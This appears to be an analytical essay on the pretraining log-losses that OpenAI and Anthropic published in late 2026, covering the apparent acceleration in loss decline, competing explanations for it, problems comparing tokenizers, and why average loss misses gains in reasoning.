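For several years the leading companies kept their models' losses secret. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly training a compressor on a very large body of data and then using it. The post gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, the networks before any reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity is the average log loss per token, in nats (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

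The test data are a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, held out from training. The first two rows below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The rest come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

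| OpenAI model | Loss, nats per token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series for the evaluator METR, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

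A power law with steadily growing computation predicts the opposite. In the first curve above, the first tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.103, the second by 0.082 and the third by 0.065. So something besides steady scaling must have changed in 2026, unless the measurements are misleading.

thezvi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's perplexity graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. thezvi doubts Ord's explanation but is concerned that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. That could distort the early part of the curve, but it wouldn't explain a fall that began in 2026.

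gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, that its spring 2026 model combined the research of that whole period, and that the company then had unused computing capacity to exploit. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly delayed progress, and the rate should drop once OpenAI has caught up. gw treats this as a baseline that other explanations should have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right.

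*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures on December 4. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models, then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling beforehand while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This makes it less likely that the acceleration is only a quirk of OpenAI's test set. It also fits gw's account, under which the company that had stalled would accelerate more.

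The two companies' numbers can't be compared directly. They come from different test data, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models both have a total loss of 200 nats on a passage. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.50 nats, although they predict the passage equally well. Anthropic's lower figures therefore don't show that its models are nearer to any floor.

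### What a falling loss shows

When a newer model has a lower loss on the same data, the difference is a lower bound on how much the earlier model's predictions could have improved. OpenAI's newest model has a loss about 0.18 nats per token lower than GPT-4's, a reduction of a fifth. If the test set is sound, at least that fifth of GPT-4's loss was not noise, and the computation needed to remove it was feasible by 2026.

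Some of it may have been missing facts. Later training data can include newer programming tools, and perhaps more code that resembles OpenAI's, which would make the test easier without any improvement in learning. But better methods probably account for a good part. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and that Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the growth in capability.

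These results don't show where the floor is, since a fall from 0.91 to 0.73 is compatible with a floor of 0.70 or 0.20. A flat curve is not good evidence that the floor is near. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, differed little in pretraining. Someone who looked at those years alone might have concluded that about 0.9 nats of OpenAI's code was unpredictable. If loss had kept falling at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, getting from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years.

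Extrapolating the steep part is no safer. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but not knowing what they will be. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Even if we knew the floor, we would still have to find out what a model near it could do.

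### Abilities that the average loss misses

Average loss per token can hide large improvements on the few tokens that matter. Suppose a 10,000-token proof turns on one step, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%. This lowers the total loss by 4.5 nats, or about 0.0005 nats per token over the whole proof. That is far less than the difference between successive models in the table, and a model could get the same reduction by guessing variable names a little better. So even if models can improve by only a few hundredths of a nat per token before reaching the floor, that improvement could include a lot of valuable reasoning.

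Models can also gain abilities with almost no change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit on development, because loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

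The reverse also seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but the general capability indices did not speed up to match. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that improving this can raise benchmark scores with little change in the base model's loss. If this is right, the balance between lower loss and better use of long outputs in OpenAI's progress shifted over time.

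Whether a model can reason before it predicts affects which structure it can predict with the available compute. The published losses measure how well a network predicts each token in a single pass, and overfeed.news reports that OpenAI said written-out reasoning doesn't lower them. If a text gives two long numbers and then their product, a model may get most of the product's digits wrong in a single pass but could work them out in a page of arithmetic. Those digits add to the measured loss, but a model that can stop and calculate doesn't need a better base network to predict them.
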